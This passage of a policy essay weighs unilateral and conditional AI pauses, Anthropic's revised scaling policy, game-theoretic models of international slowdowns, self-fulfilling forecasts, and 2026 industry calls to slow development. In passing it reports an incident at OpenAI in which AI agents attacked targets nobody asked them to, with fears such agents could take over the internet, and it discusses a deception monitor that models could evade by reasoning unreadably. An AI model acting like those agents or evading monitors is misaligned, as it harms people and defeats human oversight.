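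Mowshowitz also argues that many efforts help both plans. For example, a departing employee's warning could persuade lawmakers to require outside monitoring of AI companies, which would be useful whether or not a pause followed. It could also embarrass the company into spending more on safety. But the same resignation could convince managers that safety researchers are disloyal and should see fewer of the company's plans. To find out which outcome is more common, one could check whether companies replaced the people who left in earlier resignations and whether their safety budgets grew afterward.

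Different people's efforts can also complement each other. Mowshowitz agrees that the world as a whole should work for a pause and prepare the fallback, but doubts that each person has to do both. A campaigner can spend all her time on a treaty because other people are working on safety inside companies. This answers the complaint that she is neglecting the fallback, but less well if she also tells everyone inside the companies to resign, because she is relying on their work.

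Mowshowitz's objection that there are more than two outcomes also applies to the calculation above. A campaign that fails to win a global pause might still win a year-long national slowdown. The calculation counts that as complete failure. If campaigning for a pause makes such partial successes more likely, its benefits are larger than the calculation suggests.

### Pauses that end if rivals keep going

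In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026), an AI safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, argues that Alexander criticized a weak version of a unilateral pause. Irving agrees that a company could do harm by stopping permanently while its rivals continue, but says it can also pause alone and resume if nobody follows.

In Irving's version, a leading company announces that it has stopped its largest training runs and perhaps its smaller-scale capabilities research. The company defines the pause itself, so it can fit the rules to its existing teams without waiting for an agreement. It moves the affected staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them, and invites other companies and governments to help improve the definition over time. If its pause doesn't cause others to pause, the company resumes training.

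This falls outside Alexander's definition of SURA because it includes a plan in case the race continues. Irving says Alexander admits this deep in his post. So Alexander could be right about SURA and still have given little reason to reject a temporary pause.

A temporary pause would also do less damage. Suppose that, in the first illustration, it reduces survival under the fallback from 60% to 59% rather than to 55%. If it still raises the chance of a pause to 13%, total survival is 63.4%, just above the 63.3% without it. If it raises the chance only to 12%, perhaps because rivals expect the company to give in soon, the total is 63.1%. These totals are so close that a company could easily make pausing the better choice by keeping its staff busy with useful alignment work.

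The difficulty is knowing when to resume. Irving doesn't think a promise to pause only if others do is easier to get from a company than a promise to pause regardless, even though it commits the company to less. The company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, which companies rarely do. For example, a rival might stop its large training runs but quietly continue research that makes the next one more efficient. Irving's own plan has some of the same difficulty, because someone at the company must decide whether its pause has influenced anyone, and managers who are losing money will be inclined to decide that it hasn't.

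A country could also pause first and resume later. Eli Lifland (2026) proposes this in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project in response to an essay in which Amodei called a pause in development infeasible and undesirable. Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious. American negotiators would then try very hard for a deal. American development would resume only if talks failed and China's government seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing to China.

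MIRI thinks the nearest Chinese company would need about six months to catch up. If the talks took longer than that, the United States would start the fallback with no lead left to use for safety work. Lifland accepts this kind of risk partly because he thinks making AI very safe will take many years, so keeping the American lead would not provide enough time anyway.

### Whether the fallback is a race for dominance

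Alexander's case depends on the fallback being worth protecting, and Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, doubts that it is. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes the fallback that Alexander hopes for in four steps:

1. The careful AI companies race to get as far ahead of the others as possible.
2. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree a pause among themselves.
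3. They put all their effort into making one AI system safe.
4. They release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up.

Buterin says this is in practice "basically the exact same thing" as an openly domineering plan to win the race. In both, people who believe powerful AI is dangerous and that they are the good guys conclude they should build it first.

Buterin draws on one of Alexander's own essays, *Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons*, which recommends methods that work better for people who are right. Logical argument is one, because good arguments are easier to find for true claims than for false ones. Violence works equally well for anyone. Racing is more like violence, since any company that thinks well of itself can use the same reasoning to justify racing, and the fastest will win whether or not it is the most deserving. Buterin wants people to act in ways that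 would make the world better if everyone did the same. He says he has only medium confidence in his argument.

Buterin is right that outsiders would have trouble telling the two plans apart. A Chinese official who sees an American company speeding up cannot know that it plans to stop later, and will probably respond as if it doesn't. But the plans would have very different results if the companies did stop and used the time well. His objection is therefore strongest if they would not stop, or would have too little time when they did.

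They may well have too little time. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) argues that Anthropic is following a plan much like this one and will probably have a lead of less than a month to spend on alignment. That is less than the two to nine months in Greenblatt's Plan C and closer to his Plan D. On his figures, the chance of survival under the fallback would then be about 55% instead of 80%. The fallback becomes much less attractive, but 55% is still well above the 28% at which stopping becomes worthwhile in the illustration. CA23 also mentions points in Anthropic's favour, including its influence on policy and on its competitors' safety practices, some of which it would lose by stopping.

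Alexander replied to Buterin on social media, and Ben Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes part of the reply. Alexander says that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepts that the companies might fail to agree one. But when people try to strike a fair bargain and fail, he doesn't think they should then press the better side to surrender. He compares this to four other cases:

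- He thinks both main American parties behave badly, but supports the Democrats as the lesser evil and would not want their candidates to drop out.
- He thinks countries should do everything they can to avoid war, but would not ask Ukraine to surrender or its soldiers to desert.
- He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons, but not one country alone while its enemies keep theirs.
- He wishes nobody used Twitter, but stays on it so that bad people don't dominate the discussion.

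Pace answers with analogies of his own. In one, drug cartels in Mexico are preparing to overthrow the government, and a second group of citizens arms itself to do so first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government, if it defeats the cartels, should reward the second group or arrest them too. In another, a safety-minded company starts building a doomsday device because its competitor is building one and its own people are more upstanding. Pace asks whether an employee should stay, or leave and condemn both companies.

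The Mexican case shows what a government should do if it can stop both groups, and Alexander would presumably agree, since he wants governments to stop every company. It is less useful to a company deciding what to do when no government will act. Pace's doomsday case is closer to an employee's actual choice. It also exposes a weakness in Alexander's analogies, because a careful AI company's product might kill everyone, whereas Ukraine's army does not risk destroying Ukraine by accident and a Democratic victory does not carry its own chance of killing everyone. Alexander's comparisons hold only if having the careful company in front reduces the total danger by more than its own work adds.

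Some critics think that even this would not justify taking part. Mowshowitz says that building something that might kill everyone seems wrong whatever the consequences, although he does not usually reason this way. For someone who accepts such a moral limit, a three-point gain in total survival doesn't justify building dangerous AI, just as saving other patients doesn't justify a surgeon killing one. But the limit applies most clearly to people who make AI more capable. It is less clear why it would forbid testing a company's models for deception, and SURA tells employees who do that to resign too. Whether their work counts as helping to build the system is a moral question that can't be settled with survival figures.

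### Anthropic's revised safety policy

Anthropic used reasoning like Alexander's when it changed its own commitments in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. Under the original rules, if a model reached a certain level of ability, such as being able to help someone make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place in time or pause development and deployment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund for the research organisation GovAI, confirms that version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause.

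Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused could no longer do useful safety research. The policy acknowledges that this has not happened yet, so Anthropic was acting on a forecast. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

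Anthropic (2026) gave three more specific reasons for the change. First, the levels of ability were hard to test. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not make a strong case that they were safe, but these results did not prove that they were dangerous. Longer laboratory trials were also inconclusive, and more powerful models had arrived by the time the trials finished. Second, the American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, so Anthropic could not count on it to regulate other companies. Third, the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. For example, the research organisation RAND had concluded that nobody could yet achieve the security needed to stop the most capable governments from stealing a model.

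Only the last of these directly supports the claim that one company could not do it alone. If a test can't show whether a model is dangerous, a cautious company can still treat it as dangerous, as Anthropic says it had been doing. But uncertain results did little to persuade anyone else. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a new level, because doing so could force an expensive pause.

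Anthropic did keep some commitments to delay. If it is about to build a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models can make that case, Anthropic will delay until its safeguards are as good as theirs. But neither commitment requires a delay in the kind of close race that worries people most. If three companies are weeks apart and one of them is careless, Anthropic has no clear lead and its competitors aren't all safe. Anthropic also admits that it often won't know which situation it is in, which is Irving's worry about conditional pauses.

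In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. He asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported an executive's defence that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead".

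The old commitment was weaker than many people believed. Williams and Freund point out that the original policy let Anthropic loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, and that the second version let it do so if a competitor was about to reach the same level of ability without equivalent safeguards. They still criticise Anthropic for letting people think the promise was firm. They also think dropping it makes Anthropic more likely to release dangerous models, because breaking a public promise would have attracted more scrutiny. They add that an actual pause could have persuaded others that the danger was serious.

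Even so, they became more favourable to the revision after studying it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and they prefer an honest policy to one that a company won't follow. The new version also requires Anthropic to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, including some that it uses only internally. Their preference for an honest policy is close to the actualist's advice that Professor Procrastinate should decline the review if he won't write it. Critics can reply, as a possibilist would, that Anthropic could have paused and that its unwillingness is no excuse.

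Williams and Freund also think that a company whose problem is its competitors should push harder for regulation. Laws that bound every developer would make Anthropic likely to carry out the better plan, as the deposit does for the professor. *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles* (Irish Times, 2026) reported in June that the company wanted developers to establish a way to slow down or pause if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage. The company again warned that unilateral slowdowns could backfire.

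Anthropic never ruled out pausing alone. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy did not require it. On 30 November it took a limited step of this kind, pausing the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Lisa Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

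This pause applies only to releases. Anthropic gives up some sales, and its rivals may win customers, but it can keep training models and keep whatever research lead it has. Because a step like this leaves most of the fallback intact, Alexander's argument has little force against it, but the step also does little to slow the race.

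## How judging a slowdown unrealistic can affect its chances

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because it expected its competitors to carry on. If every company reasons this way, they all carry on, even if each would have preferred that they all stop. Their forecast is then partly self-fulfilling.

*The Feasibility of a Pause*, a response to sceptics by the campaign group PauseAI, says that people's overconfidence in their own powerlessness can only act as a self-fulfilling prophecy. That goes too far, because an accurate forecast of failure can also lead people to switch to work that succeeds. Whether pessimism makes a slowdown less likely depends largely on why governments and companies would refuse to join one.

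### A game in which the forecast matters

Suppose the American and Chinese governments must each decide whether to join a slowdown without knowing what the other will do. A government that joins gets 4 if the other joins too, because both gain time for safety work. It gets 0 if the other stays out, because it falls behind. A government that stays out gets 3 either way.

| | The other joins | The other stays out |
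|---|---|---|
| Join | 4 | 0 |
| Stay out | 3 | 3 |

If a government thinks the other will join with probability *q*, joining is worth 4*q* on average. That is better than 3 only if *q* is above 75%.

Now suppose a respected analyst announces that each government is 70% likely to join, and both believe her. Joining is then worth only 2.8, less than staying out, so both stay out, and a forecast that sounds encouraging has prevented the slowdown. If she had said 80%, joining would have been worth 3.2 and both would have joined.

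Economists call this an assurance game, because each side wants to join but needs assurance that the other will too. An analyst who says that a slowdown will certainly fail will turn out to be right, but she would also have been right if she had said that it would certainly succeed. So her correct prediction doesn't show that the slowdown was hopeless before she spoke.

Real forecasts have less influence because governments also have other information. Suppose a government gives 20% of the weight to a critic who puts the chance that its rival joins at 30%, and 80% to its own earlier estimate. If that estimate was 78%, the critic lowers it to 68% and the government stays out. If it was 95%, it falls to 82% and the government still joins. If it was 40%, the government would have stayed out anyway. One critic therefore changes the decision only when the government's earlier estimate is near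 its threshold for joining, though many critics who repeat one another can have a larger effect if the government mistakes them for independent sources.

Exaggerating the chances is risky too. If the analyst says 80% and only one government believes her, that government joins alone and gets 0 instead of 3.

### When no forecast helps

If one number in the table changes, the forecast no longer affects the outcome. Suppose a government that stays out while the other joins gets 5, because it gains a valuable lead. Even a government that is certain its rival will join now does better by staying out, since 5 is more than 4. Both stay out and get 3, although both would have preferred the 4 they could have had from both joining. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and persuading everyone that a slowdown is realistic does not solve it.

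Changing the payoffs does help. If a government that stays out while the other joins loses 2, perhaps through trade sanctions, its payoff falls from 5 back to 3. This restores the assurance game, so the governments' expectations matter again.

A LessWrong post, *Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, argues that AI development is a particularly severe case of the dilemma. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

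1. Rivals can cooperate when they expect to keep dealing with each other, because someone who cheats today loses cooperation tomorrow.
2. The race to superintelligence may have an end. Whoever first passes some level of capability can no longer be caught, so it need not fear retaliation.
3. Nobody could detect cheating in time, because the research that leads to that level can look like ordinary work or even safety work.
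4. A government therefore can't rule out that its rival is cheating, and permanent defeat would be worse than the penalty for being caught.

The post concludes that no rational government can choose to pause, however dangerous it thinks superintelligence would be. One commenter objected that a government would not be tempted to cheat if its own AI might destroy it. Grace (2023), in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, had similarly argued that one side can pull ahead and win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. The post's author replied that this makes the payoff from cheating uncertain but leaves the problem of verification, and that a pause would give the advantage to whichever actors were reckless enough to break it.

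### How danger changes the game

Katja Grace had already modeled the effect of danger in a December 2022 AI Impacts essay on slowing down AI. In her model, a side loses 1 by building powerful AI. A side that builds alone takes everything its rival has, worth 10. But if either side builds, there is a 50% chance that the AI destroys everything and each side loses 10. The table gives one side's average result.

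| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Build | −1 | −6 |

Each side does best to copy the other. If disaster were very unlikely, each would do better to build regardless of what the other did, as in the prisoner's dilemma. If disaster were nearly certain, neither would have a reason to build, even if the other did.

Under her payoffs, if the chance of disaster is some other value *d*, a side should hold back when it thinks the probability that its rival will hold back is at least 0.9/*d* − 1.

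| Chance of disaster if anyone builds | Trust needed before holding back |
|---|---|
| 40% | No amount is enough |
| 50% | 80% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 75% | 20% |
| 90% | None |

These numbers are invented, and Grace stresses how sensitive such models are to them. Still, the table shows that evidence of danger can make up for a lack of trust. A government that raises its estimate of the chance of disaster from 50% to 60% needs much less trust in its rival to join a slowdown.

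The claim that a pause is impossible is weaker once disaster is counted as a possible outcome. The post recommends the option with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is how much better a government would have done by choosing differently. But it counts getting caught as the only bad result of cheating. In Grace's game, a side that holds back can regret it by at most 9, for example if its rival builds and wins. A side that builds can regret it by 11, if its rival would have held back and the AI destroys them both. The post's rule then favours holding back. It would favour building only if a government valued victory more than it feared destruction.

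### Evidence about which game governments are playing

A government's statements are not enough to show which game it is in. A government in a prisoner's dilemma also wants its rival to slow down, so it has good reason to say it would slow down if others did. Even willingness to accept inspections does not settle the question, because a government in either game could gain from a deal that neither side can break.

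How governments act when nobody can check is more informative. PauseAI lists the Biological Weapons Convention among its precedents for an AI treaty, but the convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after signing it. Human cloning is a more hopeful precedent. PauseAI reports that about 60 countries have banned it fully or partly without a binding global agreement, and that there are no verified cases. However, a cloned human would give a country no military lead, so governments had little reason to cheat.

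A rival's response to restraint it can verify would be even better evidence. If one government closed some data centres and let the other confirm it, the other would follow in an assurance game but use the opportunity to get ahead in a prisoner's dilemma. Officials' private estimates of the danger would help too. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that President Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins". The remark suggests that he thinks victory is safe and valuable, though leaders also say such things to please an audience.

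The game may also depend on the size of the slowdown. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei's argument that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little strategic advantage. If he is right, the same two governments could be in an assurance game over a modest slowdown but a prisoner's dilemma over a complete halt.

### Doctors who expect death

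Medicine has unusually clear evidence of self-fulfilling judgements. *Withdrawal of support in intracerebral hemorrhage may lead to self-fulfilling prophecies* (Becker et al., 2001) reports on 87 patients who had bled into the brain. Thirty died, 23 of them after doctors withdrew life support. When the researchers added withdrawal of support to their statistical model, no other variable still helped predict who survived.

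The same researchers surveyed doctors and found that they tended to be too pessimistic about new patients. Some patients whom doctors would usually expect to do badly recovered reasonably well after aggressive treatment. But when a doctor expects a patient to die and withdraws support, the patient dies, and the death enters the records as further evidence that such patients die.

The study doesn't show that the 23 patients would have lived, because doctors may have noticed signs of severe damage that the researchers' measurements missed. Later work makes the concern more convincing, though. UMEM Educational Pearls, a teaching site for emergency doctors, summarises a study of 109 patients who received full medical support. Of these, 20.2% died within 30 days, far fewer than a standard score had predicted. But they may have been healthier to begin with, since they came from a group of 417 in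 which doctors or families had decided early against resuscitating 148.

Patients can also recover late. *Acute care of spontaneous intracerebral hemorrhage* reports that more than 40% of patients who were severely disabled 30 days after a severe brain bleed recovered good function within a year. For severe brain injuries in general, the Neurocritical Care Society recommends waiting at least 72 hours before deciding to withdraw treatment, according to *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*.

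In AI policy, funders are most like the doctor. A funder who expects a campaign to fail may stop paying for it, see it shut down, and become more confident that such campaigns fail. A commentator who calls a pause unrealistic has much less control over whether one happens, because governments can ignore her.

### Voters who think they are alone

People can also misjudge a plan because they misjudge how many others support it. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022), in *Americans experience a false social reality*, asked 6,119 Americans to estimate what share of Americans supported each of four climate policies. Actual support ranged from 66% to 80%, but the average guesses ranged from 37% to 43%. For example, 67% supported a carbon tax, and the average guess was 37%. People in every state and every group the researchers examined, including Democrats, underestimated support.

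Surveys may overstate support because some people hide unpopular opinions. *Current surveys may underestimate climate change skepticism* raises this possibility using experiments in Germany and the United States that let people express doubts indirectly. But for this to explain the gap on the carbon tax, about 30% of Americans would have had to claim support they did not feel.

Sparkman and colleagues measured the mistake but did not test whether it stopped anyone from acting. They suggest that people who wrongly believe they are in a minority may keep quiet or go along with what they think is the majority. Their silence would make the policy look even less popular. The researchers also cite earlier evidence that guesses about public opinion can lag decades behind the truth, especially when opinion has changed recently and the law has not.

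People could be underestimating support for slowing AI in the same way. PauseAI cites polls in which nearly 70% of people favour a pause. Someone who sees that governments have not paused AI might conclude that hardly anyone wants them to. Learning about the polls would give her one less reason to stay silent, but a popular policy can still fail, as most of those climate policies had. Even if the American government knew that voters supported a pause, it still would not know what China will do.

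### How campaigners and sceptics saw a slowdown before September 2026

When Grace published her essay in 2022, slowing AI had been nearly taboo among the people she knew in AI safety. They told her that careful companies and countries would slow down while reckless ones did not, that coordinating the world was hopeless, and that campaigning would turn AI researchers against them. Many also thought that too few people would ever accept that AI was dangerous.

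Grace replied that societies often hold back valuable technologies. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year. She also thought that coordination could happen without a world treaty, through stigma or similar laws in different countries. And if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China could propose that both countries slow down.

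She blamed the double standard between slowing AI and alignment research on a "can't do attitude", a habit of looking for obstacles. She objected that people had rejected the whole idea of a slowdown before thinking about it. She did not claim to have shown that one would work, and said she could go either way on particular proposals. She also guessed, more boldly, that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI labs would produce a decent slowdown, but admitted that she had little evidence for this.

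In an essay for a 2023 online forum debate, one contributor listed several possible policies and thought the best might be a permanent halt, perhaps alongside one closely supervised government project to build safe AI. The contributor then set that option aside, saying that nearly everyone agreed it was unrealistic. Yet in the same essay, the contributor was fairly optimistic that governments could enforce strict rules if they had the political will.

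The doubt was therefore mostly about whether governments would try, which campaigners might hope to change. But the essay advised against public campaigns for a pause. It argued that most would probably fail, and that successful ones might push companies to look safe instead of being safe. Other contributors, such as Nora Belrose, thought that a pause itself would do harm. So the supposed consensus was only part of what discouraged campaigning.

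ControlAI, a campaign group, later tested a similar judgement in Britain. Experts had warned it that extinction, superintelligence and binding regulation were too far from accepted opinion for politicians to discuss. Some advised it to talk about current problems instead. ControlAI raised all three subjects with politicians anyway. It says that in a little over a year it briefed more than 150 lawmakers and won the support of 112. It also credits the campaign with two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026.

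One reader objected that these results show little. By his count, only 35 of the 112 were members of the House of Commons, which has 650. He looked up five of them and found that only one had spoken publicly about superintelligence. Another motion about AI had been signed by 33 members of the Commons, so a few dozen signatures might not be hard to get. The House of Lords also debates several subjects a day and has limited power.

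ControlAI's results count against the forecast that politicians would refuse to discuss extinction. They are much weaker evidence about whether politicians would vote for a law that costs companies and investors a lot of money. To show that they would, the campaign would need supporters who put the issue ahead of others they care about. The person who devised the campaign recalls potential funders repeatedly asking why they should not back something less controversial. If a campaign loses its funding for this reason, it cannot show that the sceptics were wrong.

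By March 2026, preparing for a slowdown had support inside Anthropic, a leading AI company. Carlsmith, who works there but was writing for himself, pointed out that some opponents of restraint admit humanity might need it to survive, and wrote that if so, their plan amounts to dying. He argued for "building the brakes", which means making it possible to restrain AI development if stronger evidence of danger appears.

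Carlsmith was fairly pessimistic about national regulation and more so about international agreements. He gave several reasons:

- Inspectors can count chips far more easily than they can monitor new ideas, and better methods make any hidden chips more powerful.
- A slowdown that allows safety research, and lets development continue once it is safe, needs someone to judge each step. Countries might have to share valuable secrets to do this.
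- An agreement could concentrate power in a few hands or give authoritarian governments an advantage.
- A badly designed slowdown could cause a political backlash without making anyone safer.

But he also expected that political will might change dramatically as AI transforms the world. Someone who accepts this can think that governments would refuse a slowdown today and still want inspectors and laws ready in case they change their minds. In an assurance game, working inspections would also make agreement more likely by raising each government's confidence in the other.

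### The call to slow down in September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called for the whole industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, in the incident at OpenAI, a group of AI agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, and he worried that a similar group could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

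He proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they could check its safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access.

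Amodei still thought the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense. Researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones of that time, so he did not see what researchers would have done with the pause. By 2026, he wrote, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that an hour later Elon Musk, head of the rival company SpaceXAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that afternoon and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that evening. This is roughly what one would expect if each had been waiting for someone else to go first. But agreeing in public is easy, and David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he said, people would know that they only wanted to get regulations that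 suited them or to influence the election.

ABC News reports that Altman promised to follow Anthropic in admitting outside evaluators, and said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation before acting on safety. Evaluators could give each company a reason to believe that the others are keeping their promises, though they do not slow development themselves.

China's response was cooler. Amodei had asked for cooperation with China, but he had also asked the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and had called a Chinese lead a grave danger. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance. Yet Castillo and Chan also report that the head of China's Ministry of State Security had called for speeding up the creation of a system to manage AI security risks.

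Amodei's two requests conflict. Chip restrictions protect the American lead, so American companies can slow down for longer without falling behind, but they also make it harder for Chinese officials to believe that the United States wants a joint slowdown. Even so, the two governments found some agreement, and by November the White House had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

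That month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) repeated that AI development needed to slow but called stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. The second and third are reasons not to want a pause. The first bears on feasibility only if authoritarian states would refuse to join a pause or would cheat on it, and he had himself proposed negotiating with them.

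When Dario Amodei, who heads a leading AI company, calls a pause infeasible, he also gives others evidence about what his company will do. A government that was unsure whether American companies would accept a pause now has reason to think it less likely. Amodei may well be right that no pause is coming, but his statement could be one of the reasons.

### How much delay the promises would buy

Amodei proposed that a company that develops a much more capable model wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. Anthropic would experiment with a 14-day wait. Lifland estimated how much each wait would delay two milestones if companies applied it to every new model while AI was speeding up its own development.

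| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The delays can be longer than the wait because each new model arrives late and then has to wait too. By contrast, delaying one large training run by six weeks would put off dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, since the company's researchers would keep working in the meantime. Lifland thinks 2 to 3 days is slightly too low, and all these estimates are very uncertain.

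With 500 safety researchers, as in the earlier example, a four-week delay adds about 38 researcher-years of work, and a delay of two to three days adds three or four. These are real gains, but even the longest delay in the table is less than half a year, while Amodei hoped for an "extra year or two".

The results also bear on Grace's guess about persuading the leaders of AI labs. Four of the most important leaders agreed in a single day that development should slow, but the one waiting period in use would delay the milestones by only weeks. Their agreement in principle was not enough, though Grace may still be right that more determined leaders could achieve much more.

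A short wait could still be useful as practice. If a company can keep its newest model out of its own research for 14 days and prove this to evaluators, a 90-day rule will seem easier to adopt. If it can't, lawmakers will know to look for a rule that is easier to check.

### Bills in Congress

Congress had passed no law to slow frontier AI by early December 2026, although its members had made several proposals. At one extreme, Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a forced pause and a ban on the most advanced systems. Amodei's November essay outlined a milder law that would require companies to assess risks, undergo outside testing and let evaluators in. The law would also limit how fast AI could improve itself and allow the government to block the release or even the training of dangerous models.

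One dispute is whether a federal law should prevent states from passing stricter ones. Amodei thinks it mostly should not, and Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Both also want companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the rules.

Amodei also supports three chip bills, MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, which aim mainly to restrain China and would not make American companies slow down. Mowshowitz supports the bills, based on what he knows of them, and thinks the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. The idea of slowing AI had spread from forum posts to Congress, but nobody had yet shown that a majority would vote for a binding limit.

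### Whether advocacy, incidents or AI progress changed minds

Amodei attributes his change of mind to AI progress and the incident at OpenAI, and does not mention campaigners. His account is useful evidence, but people do not always know what influenced them, and the head of a company has reasons to present his decision as a response to facts.

AI companies were under a lot of pressure at the time. More than a thousand of their employees had called for pacing in July, and ABC News notes that an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a dire warning shortly before Amodei's essay appeared. Berkowitz adds that data centres were unpopular, the midterm elections were 51 days away, and members of Congress had begun to think a crackdown could win votes. He thinks putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid rules written by someone else.

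These causes are hard to separate because they affected one another. The incident gave campaigners an example, and they had already explained what such an incident would mean. Without those warnings, it might have looked like an ordinary software fault. But years of warnings had not produced an agreement among the leading companies before 2026, so advocacy alone was probably not enough.

China offers a rough comparison. Its leaders could read about the same incident and the same progress, but Berkowitz found no sign that they had a similar wish to stop. This may be because the American campaigns mattered, or just as easily because a country that is behind has less reason to want a slowdown.

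Researchers could learn more by comparing lawmakers whom ControlAI had briefed before the incident with similar lawmakers whom it had not. If advocacy mattered, the briefed lawmakers should have done more afterward. The comparison would have to account for the likelihood that lawmakers who agree to a briefing are already more interested. If the two groups acted alike, that would suggest that the incident or AI progress was the main reason they acted.

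### What can be learned about the early sceptics

The sceptics of 2022 and 2023 who thought that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction, or that the heads of AI companies would never support a slowdown, were wrong, but those who expected no international pause have been right so far.

It is hard to tell whether people who judged a slowdown unrealistic helped to make it so. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes the same difficulty in medicine. Hans, aged 62, is in a coma after his heart stopped. His doctors expect a very poor recovery at best, so they and his family agree to end treatment, and he dies. The decision may be reasonable, but if the forecast was wrong, nobody will ever find out. Similarly, if people who might have campaigned for a slowdown in 2022 didn't because they thought it hopeless, there is no campaign whose results could prove them wrong.

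They may still have been right. A large campaign in 2022 would have had no dramatic incident to point to, and AI was not yet speeding up its own development. The campaign might have achieved nothing, or divided politicians along party lines before the evidence arrived. In Grace's game, a government that puts the chance of disaster at 20% will build regardless of what it expects its rival to do, so more hopeful forecasts in 2022 would not have changed its decision.

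The sceptics' correct predictions don't show that they used their time well. Someone could have been right that no pause would happen by 2026 and still have missed a chance to prepare for that year, when political interest rose quickly. Treaty drafts, inspection methods and contacts with officials take time to develop, and a campaign that began in 2022 could have had them ready by then.

The best evidence about a slowdown's chances comes from people who tried despite the sceptics, just as doctors learn most about survival from patients who receive full treatment. ControlAI's campaign is one example, but a single campaign run by people who believed in it is a small sample.

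If governments accept Amodei's judgement that a pause is infeasible and never negotiate, it will be hard to find out whether he was right. They could start testing his judgement by asking him whether Anthropic would stop if inspectors confirmed that its Chinese and American rivals had stopped too. If he said yes, his forecast would depend mainly on what he expects others to do, and new evidence about them could change it. If he said no, better assurances about China would not be enough to persuade him to support a pause.

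## When critics should argue that an effort will fail

Amodei may have made a pause less likely by calling it infeasible. Anyone who publicly predicts that a safety plan will fail similarly risks making it less likely to succeed, and has to weigh that risk against the good a warning could do.

### The argument for speaking out

The case for telling people that their plan will fail has four premises:

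1. The plan's marginal value is low, so little is lost if people leave it.
2. The critic knows something that the plan's supporters do not.
3. Their effort would move to something better and not simply vanish.
4. The gain would exceed the harm to morale and cooperation.

Suppose 20 engineers are building a monitor that reads an AI system's written reasoning for signs of deception. A critic of the project works at an AI company and has learned that the company's next models will reason without writing anything readable.

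She may be right that the monitor will never work on those models, but that isn't enough to establish the first premise. The monitor could still catch deception in the systems people use today, and what the engineers learn may help them build a better one.

Unlike many critics, she satisfies the second premise. For example, someone who tells MIRI that governments will probably refuse a halt is only repeating what MIRI has published. Even so, openly stating what everyone privately knows can help if each supporter thinks no one else has doubts.

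The third premise is easy to take for granted. Some engineers might start work on a monitor that examines a model's internal activity, but others might take jobs that have nothing to do with safety. Their funder might also decide that all monitoring is a waste of money.

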